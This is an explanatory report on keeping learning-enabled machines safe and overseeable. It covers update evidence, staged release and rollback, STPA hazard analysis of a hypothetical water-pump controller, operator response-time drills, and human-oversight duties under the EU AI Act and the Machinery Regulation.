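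Developers would also like to count the old version's good record in favour of the new one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how far an old record can count in an easier case, where a self-driving car stays the same and the season changes from winter to summer. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, partly because fewer summer situations are adverse. The method then assumes the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work. An assessor would probably have less reason for confidence after an update, because weather and traffic records can show that a season is milder, but nothing comparable exists for a retrained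 network.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme on this problem in 2017, as reported in Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017). Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is safe and works correctly. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* argues that existing methods of assurance assume the system stops learning once it is in service. Most safety standards were also written for systems with human operators. Under DARPA's alternative, "continual assurance", engineers treat the assessment made at design time as provisional, and keep monitoring and re-evaluating the system as it and its surroundings change.

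The aerospace company Collins, which led one of the teams, describes the same obstacle in aviation on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. Aircraft certification assumes that engineers completely specify and verify correct behaviour before the aircraft operates. Collins and its partners planned, among other things, to limit how far a learning component may adapt during operation.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results of a programme's first 18 months. A small test aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and went around it. When something obscured its camera, it stopped until it could safely continue. Other teams tried their methods on a military off-road vehicle and on an undersea vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed. Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, said important work remained before anybody could use the technology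 in the real world. The trials tested how machines cope with surprises, and such tests are easier to arrange than tests of a machine that keeps changing.

The programme's lasting product is a public collection of tools. It includes VerifAI, which the Berkeley team used on TaxiNet, and software that proves properties of neural networks, detects unfamiliar inputs or helps engineers maintain a safety case. One tool, Revel, restricts what a controller may do during training and updates the restrictions as the controller learns. Most of the others help engineers examine one version thoroughly or catch its mistakes. They make reviews quicker and better, but do not determine how often a company may update.

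Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes an example from Collins in which engineers used such tools to analyse a Boeing network for avoiding collisions in the air. They confirmed that it always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Mathematical analysis can reveal a fault like this before it happens, so it is a valuable supplement to counting failures. It works best on small networks with a few numerical inputs. Cofer expected large networks that interpret images to remain a problem wherever aviation requires the highest level of assurance. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still described the central challenge as regaining engineering control over systems that nobody can fully specify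 or analyse.

### Approving a plan or auditing the process

Regulators have two ways to let manufacturers update products without a full approval each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a plan for future changes when it first reviews a medical device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects the changes may have.

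Suppose an infusion pump contains a network that recognises blocked tubes. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on data from new hospitals, provided that it still detects 99% of the blockages in a fixed set of test cases and raises no more false alarms than before. The plan would not cover letting the network choose the dose. As with the eye laser, people make the judgements in advance, while they have time. But they have to anticipate how retraining could go wrong, and a network can pass a fixed test while getting worse at something the test doesn't include. The plan also keeps updates slow enough to review only if it says when a person must look at the results. Otherwise, a manufacturer could follow the approved procedure by retraining the network every night and relying on an automatic test, without anyone reviewing the updates.

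International rules on software updates for road vehicles entered into force in January 2021, according to *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) in the Official Journal of the European Union. They focus on how the manufacturer manages updates. An authority assesses the management system and issues a certificate for at most three years. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, explains that the assessment involves audits and interviews, unlike assessments under conventional vehicle regulations.

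*UN Regulation No. 156* requires the manufacturer to record each update's purpose, the functions it may affect and whether it has passed verification. The manufacturer must also assess whether the update affects the vehicle's approval and whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. The latter is difficult to assess for a learning component, because retraining may change its behaviour in any situation, so the manufacturer would often need to run new tests. Drivers must be able to learn about an update's purpose and the changes it makes before the car installs it.

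The regulation sets no maximum frequency for updates, so a manufacturer with good records could comply while releasing versions faster than anyone can judge how they perform on the road. The amendments that the UN's vehicle forum adopted in November 2025 don't appear to address this. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) summarises them as a change to the rules on software identification numbers. The records are still valuable, because investigators can't connect a rise in crashes with an update unless they know which cars had which version.

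### Trial running, staged release and rollback

A company can learn a lot about an update before the update controls anything. In trial running, which engineers often call shadow mode, the new version receives the same sensor data as the old one and computes its own commands. Only the old version's commands reach the motors, so nobody is exposed to the new version during the trial. Staff then study the cases where the two differ. If the versions disagree in an important way on 2% of 1,000 daily moves and each case takes five minutes to judge, one person can review a day's cases in about an hour and forty minutes.

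However, trial running can't show where the new version's own actions would have led. If the new version would have turned left but the old version turned right, the next camera picture still shows the view on the right. A small steering error that grows over several seconds may therefore stay hidden until the new version drives.

In a staged release, the maker first installs the new version on a few machines. If it starts with four of the forty warehouses, which together make 4,000 moves a day, a doubled failure rate takes 20 days to detect. With the same five days to respond, the update controls 100,000 moves before the maker withdraws it, compared with 280,000 if every warehouse receives it at once. The protection is much greater against a disastrous update. A version that drops 1 load in 100 would drop about 40 on its first day in four warehouses, compared with about 400 in all forty.

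Staff can also compare the four warehouses with the other 36 during the same weeks, so that they don't blame the update for problems caused by a busy season. The comparison adds only about three days in this example. Somebody has to choose the four carefully, because a trial on dry, uncrowded floors is weak evidence of how the update will perform in a crowded warehouse with a wet loading dock.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, shortens the response time. It works only if the company has kept that version and it still suits the current maps, sensors and other software. Regulation 156 requires a vehicle to be able to restore the old version or enter a safe state when an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. It does not require the same when an update installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive worse, which is the more likely problem with a learning component. A vehicle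 that learns in service also needs saved copies for rollback, and supervisors need to know that it has returned to its earlier behavior.

### Known faults that wait for a repair

A slow update process leaves machines running with known faults. Tesla has said that newer software would have prevented some of its cars' crashes in poor visibility. That is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible that some people are hurt by faults the maker has already corrected. The case for speed is even stronger for security flaws, because attackers exploit them quickly.

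The warehouses show how much harm delaying a repair can do. Suppose the current version drops 2 loads in 10,000 and a repair should halve that. Confirming the improvement takes about 100,000 moves, or 25 days in four warehouses. Meanwhile, the other 36 warehouses drop about 90 loads that the repair would have prevented. If the maker instead watches the four warehouses for one day and then releases the repair everywhere, that number falls to about four. One day is far too short to prove that the repair works as well as hoped, but it is long enough to expose a disastrous mistake. The maker can keep counting drops after the full release and roll back the repair if the results are poor.

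This reasoning justifies haste only for repairs. An update that lets the vehicles drive faster or handle a new kind of load prevents no known harm, so developers can wait for the full evidence before releasing it. They should therefore release repairs separately, because any new features bundled with a repair would be rushed into service along with it.

The company can also restrict the machine while people review the repair. If the fault is that vehicles detect low objects only at close range, staff can lower the top speed that afternoon so the vehicles still stop in time. The warehouse moves fewer pallets until the repair is ready, and staff must then lift the limit only on vehicles that have received the repair.

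## Managing the risk at each stage of the system's life

Life-cycle risk management means identifying, reducing and rechecking risks at every stage of a system's life. When the evidence at one stage is too weak, the work goes back to an earlier one. Many decisions about oversight have to be made long before anybody needs them. For example, warehouse staff can quickly lower a machine's speed limit only if the designers let staff change it and a manager has already decided who may do so.

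An imaginary water company runs ten similar treatment works from one control room, with a single operator on duty at night. At each works, filters feed 400 cubic metres of water an hour into a tank that holds 300, and a pump sends the water on to a town. Chlorine needs time in the tank to kill germs, so the company requires the volume of water in the tank divided by the pump's flow rate to stay above 30 minutes. This figure is normally 45 minutes. The company is considering a learning controller that would set the pump's speed to save electricity.

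### Whether to use learning at all

A conventional controller that follows a timetable might cut the electricity bill by 6%, and a learning one by 10%. If each works spends €120,000 a year on pumping, the difference is worth €48,000 a year across the ten works. The company has to pay for operator drills, tests after each update and somebody to look for drift out of this sum. If these cost €30,000, the project is just worthwhile. If the project also needs a second operator at night, it loses money. The company should therefore include oversight in its first estimate, because managers who have already bought the controller will have a strong reason to conclude that one operator is enough.

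*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine cyber and security agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumps. The agencies advise owners to check whether an established technology already meets their needs before considering AI. Their fictional example is a system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. False alarms must be rare so that operators don't tire of them, but the example doesn't define "rare" or limit how much of the operators' time the system may take.

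The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, organisations should consider viable non-AI alternatives when they work out what resources they need to manage the risks.

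The company also has to decide how much authority to give the controller. In *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024) argue that a model should work autonomously only after it has achieved mastery, meaning that it undisputedly outperforms human experts at the task. A "zone of uncertainty" comes before mastery, when it is hard to decide which work to give to a person and which to the model. The pump controller could master ordinary days within months and still have data from only two storms. A sensible plan would let it advise the operator first, then control the pump within narrow limits, and never let it change those limits.

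The evidence from this stage is a written comparison of the learning system with the conventional controller, a timetable, including the cost of oversight. If the learning system has no advantage once the company counts that cost, the company should install the timetable.

### Commands that come too late

Traditional hazard analysis divides a machine into parts and asks how each might fail. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains a method that also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. It gives the example of a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate and the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, did not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft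 accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment.

The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why an unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect.

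A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because somebody or something gives it in the wrong circumstances, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it lasts for the wrong length of time. Leveson and Thomas apply the same questions to people as to software. For the pump, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Command | Missing | Wrong circumstances | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
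|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller speeds up the pump | Pressure drops while firefighters are drawing water | The tank is already low | The pump speeds up only after pressure has dropped | The pump keeps its high speed until the tank is too low |
| Operator switches to the conventional controller | The learning controller keeps pumping too fast | The conventional controller has lost its reading of the tank's level | The operator switches after undertreated water has left the tank | Does not apply to a single action |

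Analysts then turn each unsafe command into a requirement. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes create a hazard if they come on more than "TBD" (to be determined) seconds after touchdown, so they must come on within that time. The engineers on each project have to supply the number.

For the water company, the number depends on the highest flow the controller can command. Suppose it wrongly raises the flow to Q cubic metres an hour while the filters still deliver 400. The tank loses Q − 400 an hour, and the water no longer gets its 30 minutes once the volume falls below Q ÷ 2. In hours, the time available is

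t = (300 − Q/2) ÷ (Q − 400)

| Highest flow the controller may command (m³/h) | Time for the operator to act |
|---|---|
| 600 | none |
| 550 | 10 minutes |
| 525 | 18 minutes |
| 500 | 30 minutes |
| 450 | 90 minutes |

Lowering the maximum from 550 to 500, a reduction of 9%, triples the time. Other hazards develop too quickly for people to respond at any setting. If the pump stops abruptly, a pressure wave can burst a water main within seconds, so the company needs an automatic limit on how quickly the pump's speed may change.

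The analysts must also ask why an operator might act too late. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, lists missing, delayed or unclear information, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and errors in written procedures. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that commands with the wrong timing or duration may be particularly hard to prevent in AI systems because people and machines can work at different speeds.

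STPA is a worst-case analysis, so Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists or an alert operator would probably recover. This rule is useful for a learning controller because analysts can easily end an awkward discussion by saying that the operator will notice.

Learning makes the analysis harder. *RL-STPA* (2026) observes that the steps match the engineered parts of a conventional system but need a new interpretation for a trained neural network. Engineers can read a timetable to see when it would speed up the pump, but with a network they have to turn each unsafe command in the table into a test and search for conditions that produce it. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) doubt that STPA, as currently applied to automated driving, captures how decisions by managers and regulators contribute to accidents, though they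 think analysts could extend it to do so.

This stage produces a list of unsafe commands, each with a requirement that gives a specific time where timing matters. If a hazard leaves the operator too little time to respond and no automatic safeguard can cover it, the company has to reconsider the controller's authority or the whole project.

### Too much to understand in ten minutes

An operator may receive the alarm at once and still need most of the ten minutes to understand it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose that designers look for such failures of teamwork before they build anything. Their method has five steps:

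1. Draw what the person and the machine each do as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which may run at very different speeds.
2. Mark each point where information passes between the loops.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures at each point. For example, the machine's output may be inaccurate or unstable, or the person may use it in a way the designer did not intend.
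4. Describe each failure in terms of the actual application.
5. Trace its causes and its consequences through the diagram.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional system that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should land. A real incident inspired the example. In December 2023, an airliner declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy and complex workload missed an opportunity to land it sooner. The fictional system's recommended order might keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. Larwood and colleagues suggest that after several incomprehensible recommendations, a controller may start to ignore the system or accept its advice without understanding it.

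Suppose the water company's screen explains each change in flow with 14 graphs, and operators need six minutes to work out whether the controller is responding to a fire or has made a mistake. That leaves only four of the ten minutes. If designers discover this while the system is still on paper, they can put the predicted time in the tank at the top of the screen, next to the town's water pressure. After installation, the same change would require new software, new training and new drills.

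The proposal is short, and Larwood and colleagues don't test it on a real system or compare it with existing methods. They list excessive thinking time as a failure but don't explain how to measure it, and they leave treating time more fully to later work. The company can still use the proposal to decide what to look for in its pump drills.

### Specifying a component that learns

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies committee report, examines what has to change when engineers put learning components into safety-critical machines. It compares an image classifier that is right 97% of the time with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times too high. The comparison is rough, because most misclassified photographs would harm nobody, but it explains why the committee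 expects the rest of the system to close a gap that existing learning methods can't close alone.

A learning component's specification consists largely of its training examples. The National Academies therefore recommend that designers start by listing scenarios and then decide, for each one, how accurate the component must be and what data it needs. The water company's list would include storms, burst mains, firefighting and failed sensors. As with Boeing's taxiing system, an average can hide failures in the scenarios that matter most. If mains burst in one hour out of 1,000, the controller could keep the water in the tank long enough in 99.9% of hours and still fail every time a main bursts.

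The committee also wants each learning component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and the whole system to recognise when it is outside the conditions its designers intended. If the system is unsure, it should act more cautiously while it gathers information. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches. The pump controller could likewise return to 400 cubic metres an hour and call the operator. The tank neither fills nor empties at that rate, so the operator has more time to respond when the controller is least reliable.

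A separate team should write its own test requirements and collect its own test data, so that it doesn't repeat the developers' oversights. Nobody can fully test a detector of unfamiliar inputs before release, because the tests can include only inputs that somebody anticipated. The company should therefore record the detector's reliability as an assumption and watch for evidence against it in service. If the controller fails in any scenario, the developers should collect more data and retrain it, even if its average performance is good. If more training doesn't help, the company can exclude that scenario and have the conventional controller handle it.

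### Timing the operators

Next, the company has to find out whether its operators can act within ten minutes. It runs drills in which a simulated fault appears on the control room's screens, without warning, during normal night shifts. If operators respond in time in all of 59 drills, the company can be 95% confident that they would do so at least 95% of the time. To show the same for 99%, it needs 299 drills without a late response, which would take almost six years at one drill a week.

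Leaving a wide margin takes less work than such precise measurement. Suppose operators are late in three of the first 20 drills, and the slowest takes 14 minutes. The company would do better to go back to the design and lower the maximum flow to 500 than to train the operators and restart the count. Operators would then have 30 minutes, more than twice what the slowest one needed. The controller would save a little less electricity, and the company would still run its 59 drills, because someone could still need 40 minutes.

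Drills also have to include the operator's other work. If the ten works normally produce six alarms an hour at night and each takes four minutes, alarms take up 40% of the operator's time. A storm that muddies the river could raise the rate to 20 alarms an hour, which would take 80 minutes to handle. The company therefore sets a limit of 12 alarms an hour for one operator, or 80% of the operator's time. When alarms exceed that limit, all ten pumps switch to their conventional controllers until a second operator arrives. The storm's other alarms continue, but the operator no longer has to judge ten learning controllers as well.

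NIST points towards a limit of this kind. According to EPIC's summary in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, NIST suggests that organisations set risk criteria to guide how they allocate resources for oversight. NIST leaves the choice of criteria to each organisation.

The drill records and the staffing calculation are the evidence from this stage. If the company has not tested switching ten pumps at once, it should treat that as missing evidence, because the switch itself could go wrong in a storm.

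### The safety case and the decision to release

A safety case is a structured argument, based on all this evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600 is a widely known standard for safety cases for autonomous products. As the National Academies explain, each safety claim needs supporting evidence and reasoning, and the documents must cover design decisions, risk assessments, tests and protective measures, and be updated as the system changes.

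One claim in the pump's safety case is that an operator can prevent undertreated water from reaching the town. The calculation of the 30 minutes and the 59 drills support this claim. A good reviewer will look for the assumptions behind it. The 30 minutes start when the alarm sounds, and the alarm depends on a flow meter. If the meter sticks at 400, the operator gets no warning and the drill results are irrelevant. To close this gap, the company returns to the design stage and adds a second meter of a different type and an independent alarm for a falling tank level.

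The University of York's AMLAS method covers the part of a safety case that concerns the learning component, from safety requirements through data, training and testing to installation. Those requirements have to come from an analysis of the whole system, so a company that used only AMLAS could produce a sound argument about its neural network without ever measuring how long an operator takes to respond.

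Burton and McDermid add that a company should choose its risk indicators when it puts a system into service, along with a baseline from similar or earlier systems. For the pump, the indicators might be the lowest time in the tank each day and the number of late responses in drills. The conventional controller's record might be the baseline for the time in the tank. If the company chose the indicators after a bad month, it would be tempted to pick the ones that looked good.

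Someone who doesn't depend on the project's success should decide whether to release the controller. That person can approve it in steps, starting with a trial at one plant, and can return the case to the people who wrote it at any step. The nine agencies similarly advise companies to test AI first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then to connect it to a working plant.

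### The nine agencies on running the plant

The nine agencies published their voluntary guidance in December 2025, with contributions from BP, Cisco and other companies. The agencies want owners to understand AI, consider whether it suits their plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

They distinguish passive systems, whose recommendations staff can put through the usual procedure for changes, from active ones that directly influence control. They urge caution with active systems because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". This practical advice to the owners of dams, power stations and waterworks addresses a concern close to Wiener's about criticism that comes too late.

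The agencies therefore advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They cite safety and latency, since an AI system may respond too slowly for a plant's strict timing requirements. Having a human in the loop improves safety but adds delay, so the sensible reading is that conventional automation should control any process that needs a response within a second.

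When AI updates the control logic, the agencies recommend adding points where a person can intervene. Safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the system's state can trigger them. In the waterworks, the controller might need approval to go above 450 cubic metres an hour, to continue when the two flow meters disagree, or to resume after a power cut. Each of these is a hold point, so the company has to count the approvals in the operator's workload.

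Owners should also set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual operation, for example when the AI's performance drops too low. CISA and its partners point out that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail, so staff should add these to their safety and emergency procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. CISA and its partners also consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions in such plants.

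Much of the guidance concerns control-room operators. The agencies share Bainbridge's concern that manual skills fade, and want owners to know how many false alarms to expect for each real one. They recommend training operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses, and giving them written procedures for intervening.

Suppliers can weaken these arrangements without the owner's knowledge, because some equipment now comes with AI built in. The agencies suggest contracts that require suppliers to disclose such features, let the operator switch them off, and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Owners should log the AI's decisions under a separate identity so investigators can distinguish them from a person's. They should also prefer sending data out of the control network to the AI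 over giving the AI permanent access to the network.

This framework is the most directly useful one for a water company. It identifies where people should intervene, but the company still has to work out how quickly they must act there and how many people it needs.

### Monitoring, change and retirement

Once the pump is in service, the company compares its indicators with the baseline and repeats some of the drills. It also sets thresholds for switching back to the conventional controller, which might take over when the time in the tank falls below 35 minutes or when the detector has reported unfamiliar inputs for 15 minutes. If the conventional controller takes over several times a month, the company sends the learning controller back for retraining, because each handover disturbs the system and the operator will begin to see handovers as routine.

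NIST is preparing a version of its framework for critical infrastructure such as water and power. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) gives examples of systems it might cover, including an optimiser that, in adverse conditions, reduces its performance gradually and openly while alerting human supervisors. The pump controller is such an optimiser. An alert sent as performance begins to decline gives the operator much more time than one sent when the conventional controller takes over.

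A review of software updates would miss a change in the plant itself, just as it would miss drift. Suppose the company closes a tenth of the tank for repairs, which leaves 270 cubic metres. At the maximum flow of 500, the operator would have 12 minutes instead of 30, and the slowest operator in the drills took 14. The company should therefore send the case back to hazard analysis when the maintenance team issues the work order, and lower the maximum flow to 450 during the repairs, which would give the operator 54 minutes.

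Updates to the controller need the same testing, release and rollback controls as any learning component. According to EPIC, NIST suggests that organisations plan resources specifically for systems that update themselves, and have protocols and metrics for deciding when to bypass or deactivate a system. NIST also asks them to decide how often to review their risk management and to have procedures for retiring AI systems safely.

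The risks of retiring the system are easy to neglect because retirement seems to remove a risk. After eight years, the conventional controller may have settings that no longer suit the town, and most operators may never have relied on it for a whole shift. The company can avoid this by running each works on the conventional controller for one week every three months. If the operators struggle during that week, the company can't yet retire the learning controller safely or count on switching back to the conventional one in an emergency. It should fix this immediately, even if retirement is years away.

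### Which frameworks ask for a number

None of these frameworks requires a company to measure its intervention time or set a staffing limit.

| Framework | Intervention time | Staffing |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Analysts can set a time limit for each command, and the project supplies the number | No limit |
| National Academies | No required measurement | No limit |
| NIST's framework | Organisations define, assess and document how oversight works | Risk criteria guide the resources, with no figure |
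| NIST's concept note for critical infrastructure | Alerts to supervisors and fail-safe operation, with no figure | No limit |
| Safety cases | Evidence needed if the company claims that people can act in time | Evidence needed if the claim depends on staffing |
| Larwood and colleagues | Excessive thinking time counts as a failure, with no way to measure it | No limit |
| Nine agencies | Intervention points and reversion thresholds, with no figure | No limit |

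System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes closest to requiring a time limit, because an analyst who describes a control action as "too late" has to ask how late that is. A safety case can be as demanding if a reviewer insists on evidence, but a company can also word its claims to avoid the question.

In its item on human oversight, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.5*, NIST asks organisations to define, assess and document their oversight processes in line with their own policies. The water company could write that a trained operator supervises all ten works at night, assess this once a year by interviewing the operators, and file the result. It would then have a documented process without knowing whether anyone could act within ten minutes. Manheim and Homewood warn that requirements for human oversight risk codifying vague or inconsistent ideas of what it means, and they name NIST's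 framework among the texts that use the term.

The best evidence for any of these frameworks shows that they find hazards, but not that they prevent accidents, which also depends on someone removing the hazards. Leveson, who developed STPA, and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. In some cases the analysts had not been told about a real accident, and only STPA identified its cause. The National Academies found little research, few standards and little established practice for evaluating learning components already in service.

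## What the law requires of human oversight

The water company can ignore the advice of NIST and the nine agencies, which is voluntary, but it could be fined or forced to switch the controller off if it breaks a law. Laws on human oversight generally require a machine's maker to give people a way to stop the machine, but few require proof that those people would act in time.

### Five duties in the EU AI Act

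The main safety duties in the EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, concern "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If an infusion pump contains a network that recognises blocked tubes, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 14*, *Article 15* and *Article 26* give the current wording of four important articles.

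Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks to an acceptable level throughout the system's life, using its own analysis and data collected while the system is in use. Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set in advance. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the information it supplies. For example, a hospital that puts one nurse in charge of forty pumps creates a risk that the manufacturer can warn about but may be unable to prevent.

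Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article sets no time limits for these actions. A stop button that always takes effect after the injury could hardly count as effective oversight, but the article doesn't specify how often an intervention must succeed or how to measure this. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own. It comes slightly closer to addressing timing, calling for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". It also calls for built-in limits that the system can't override.

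Under Article 15, the provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions. If the system keeps learning while in use, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if nurses check only the tubes that the network flags, the new training data will contain few of the blockages the network missed. The article doesn't limit how fast a system may change.

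Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use without undue delay if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The article sets no minimum number of staff and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. However, the deployer must take measures to follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions limit each nurse to supervising ten pumps, the hospital has to respect that limit, so the provider can in effect set a staffing rule.

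Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale and throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*, 2024). A careful manufacturer would include the time nurses take to respond to an alarm, but the article doesn't specifically require this.

Providers show compliance through technical documents and a conformity assessment, which for many medical devices involves an independent body. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements* puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 14 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Authorities can also order a provider to correct a product or take it off the market.

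### Which machines the Act covers, and from when

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* compares the old dates with the new ones:

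| System | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists separately, such as safety components in water or electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in machinery | 2 August 2027, directly under the Act | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |

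These dates cover the duties in Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the monitoring duty in Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some regulated products. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so it is unclear who must comply with the duty until those rules apply.

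A manufacturer may also keep selling a type and model that was on the market before the relevant date, without meeting the new requirements, until it changes the design significantly. This could discourage improvements, because a redesign that makes a pump safer may subject it to the full set of duties. Providers and deployers of existing systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

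The Act applies directly to few of the machines for which seconds matter most. It leaves cars, aircraft and tractors to the laws for their own sectors, and the Omnibus added machinery to that group. The five articles therefore don't apply directly to a self-driving car, a pallet vehicle or a factory robot, but they can apply to an infusion pump or a surgical robot.

The water company's pump controller is harder to classify. Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The preamble excludes systems meant solely to optimise performance, and a supplier could argue that the controller only saves electricity. A regulator could reply that a controller failure might send undertreated water to a town. The definition's wording supports the regulator, but the company would be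 wise to settle the question before it buys the controller.

### Machines that keep learning

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It puts the design duties on the manufacturer. It contains more about human pace than the AI Act does, although much of it concerns ordinary machines.

The regulation requires machines that a driver controls while walking to travel at a speed "compatible with the pace of a driver on foot". This is the most literal form of Wiener's demand. If neither the operator nor the machine can check that nobody is in the danger zone before the machine starts, the machine must give a warning early enough for anyone in danger to leave or prevent the start. The manufacturer has to work out how long that takes. The regulation's ergonomic principles for reducing fatigue and stress include avoiding a work rate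 set by the machine and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Bainbridge warned against relying on that kind of monitoring forty years earlier.

Other requirements deal with "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase that better fits a component that keeps learning than one fixed at release. Manufacturers must assess the hazards they can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The control system must allow records of safety-related decisions to be kept for one year and a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years.

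For a driverless pallet vehicle, the manufacturer must, where relevant, provide a "supervisory function" that lets a person remotely stop the vehicle, start it or move it to a safe position. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the vehicle's operation and alert them to present or impending dangers. The vehicle can't run if the function is off. But the regulation describes this surveillance as "non permanent", so the supervisor need not watch continuously. It also doesn't limit how many vehicles one person may supervise or how long they may take to respond.

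The regulation requires the vehicle to perform its safety functions itself, even while it is following a remote order, so split-second protection doesn't depend on the supervisor. The vehicle must also work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Emergency stops are a backup to other safeguards and can't replace them, and a manufacturer may omit one that wouldn't reduce the risk. Relying on the vehicle's own safety functions is sensible when it needs 2.3 metres to stop, but it gives less protection against hazards that only a person would recognise.

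Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but according to a summary by the European Parliament, an independent body must assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning to ensure a safety function. A pallet vehicle would need this assessment if a classifier that keeps learning decided when to stop for people. A manufacturer that uses a conventional scanner and brake for stopping avoids this particular requirement, which gives it a commercial reason to choose the simpler safeguard.

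If a machine presents a risk and breaks the rules, national authorities can require the company to correct it. If the company doesn't, they can ban or recall the machine. They can also act against a machine that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, which could matter where supervisors have a working stop button but no time to use it. Member states set the penalties, which may be criminal for serious breaches.

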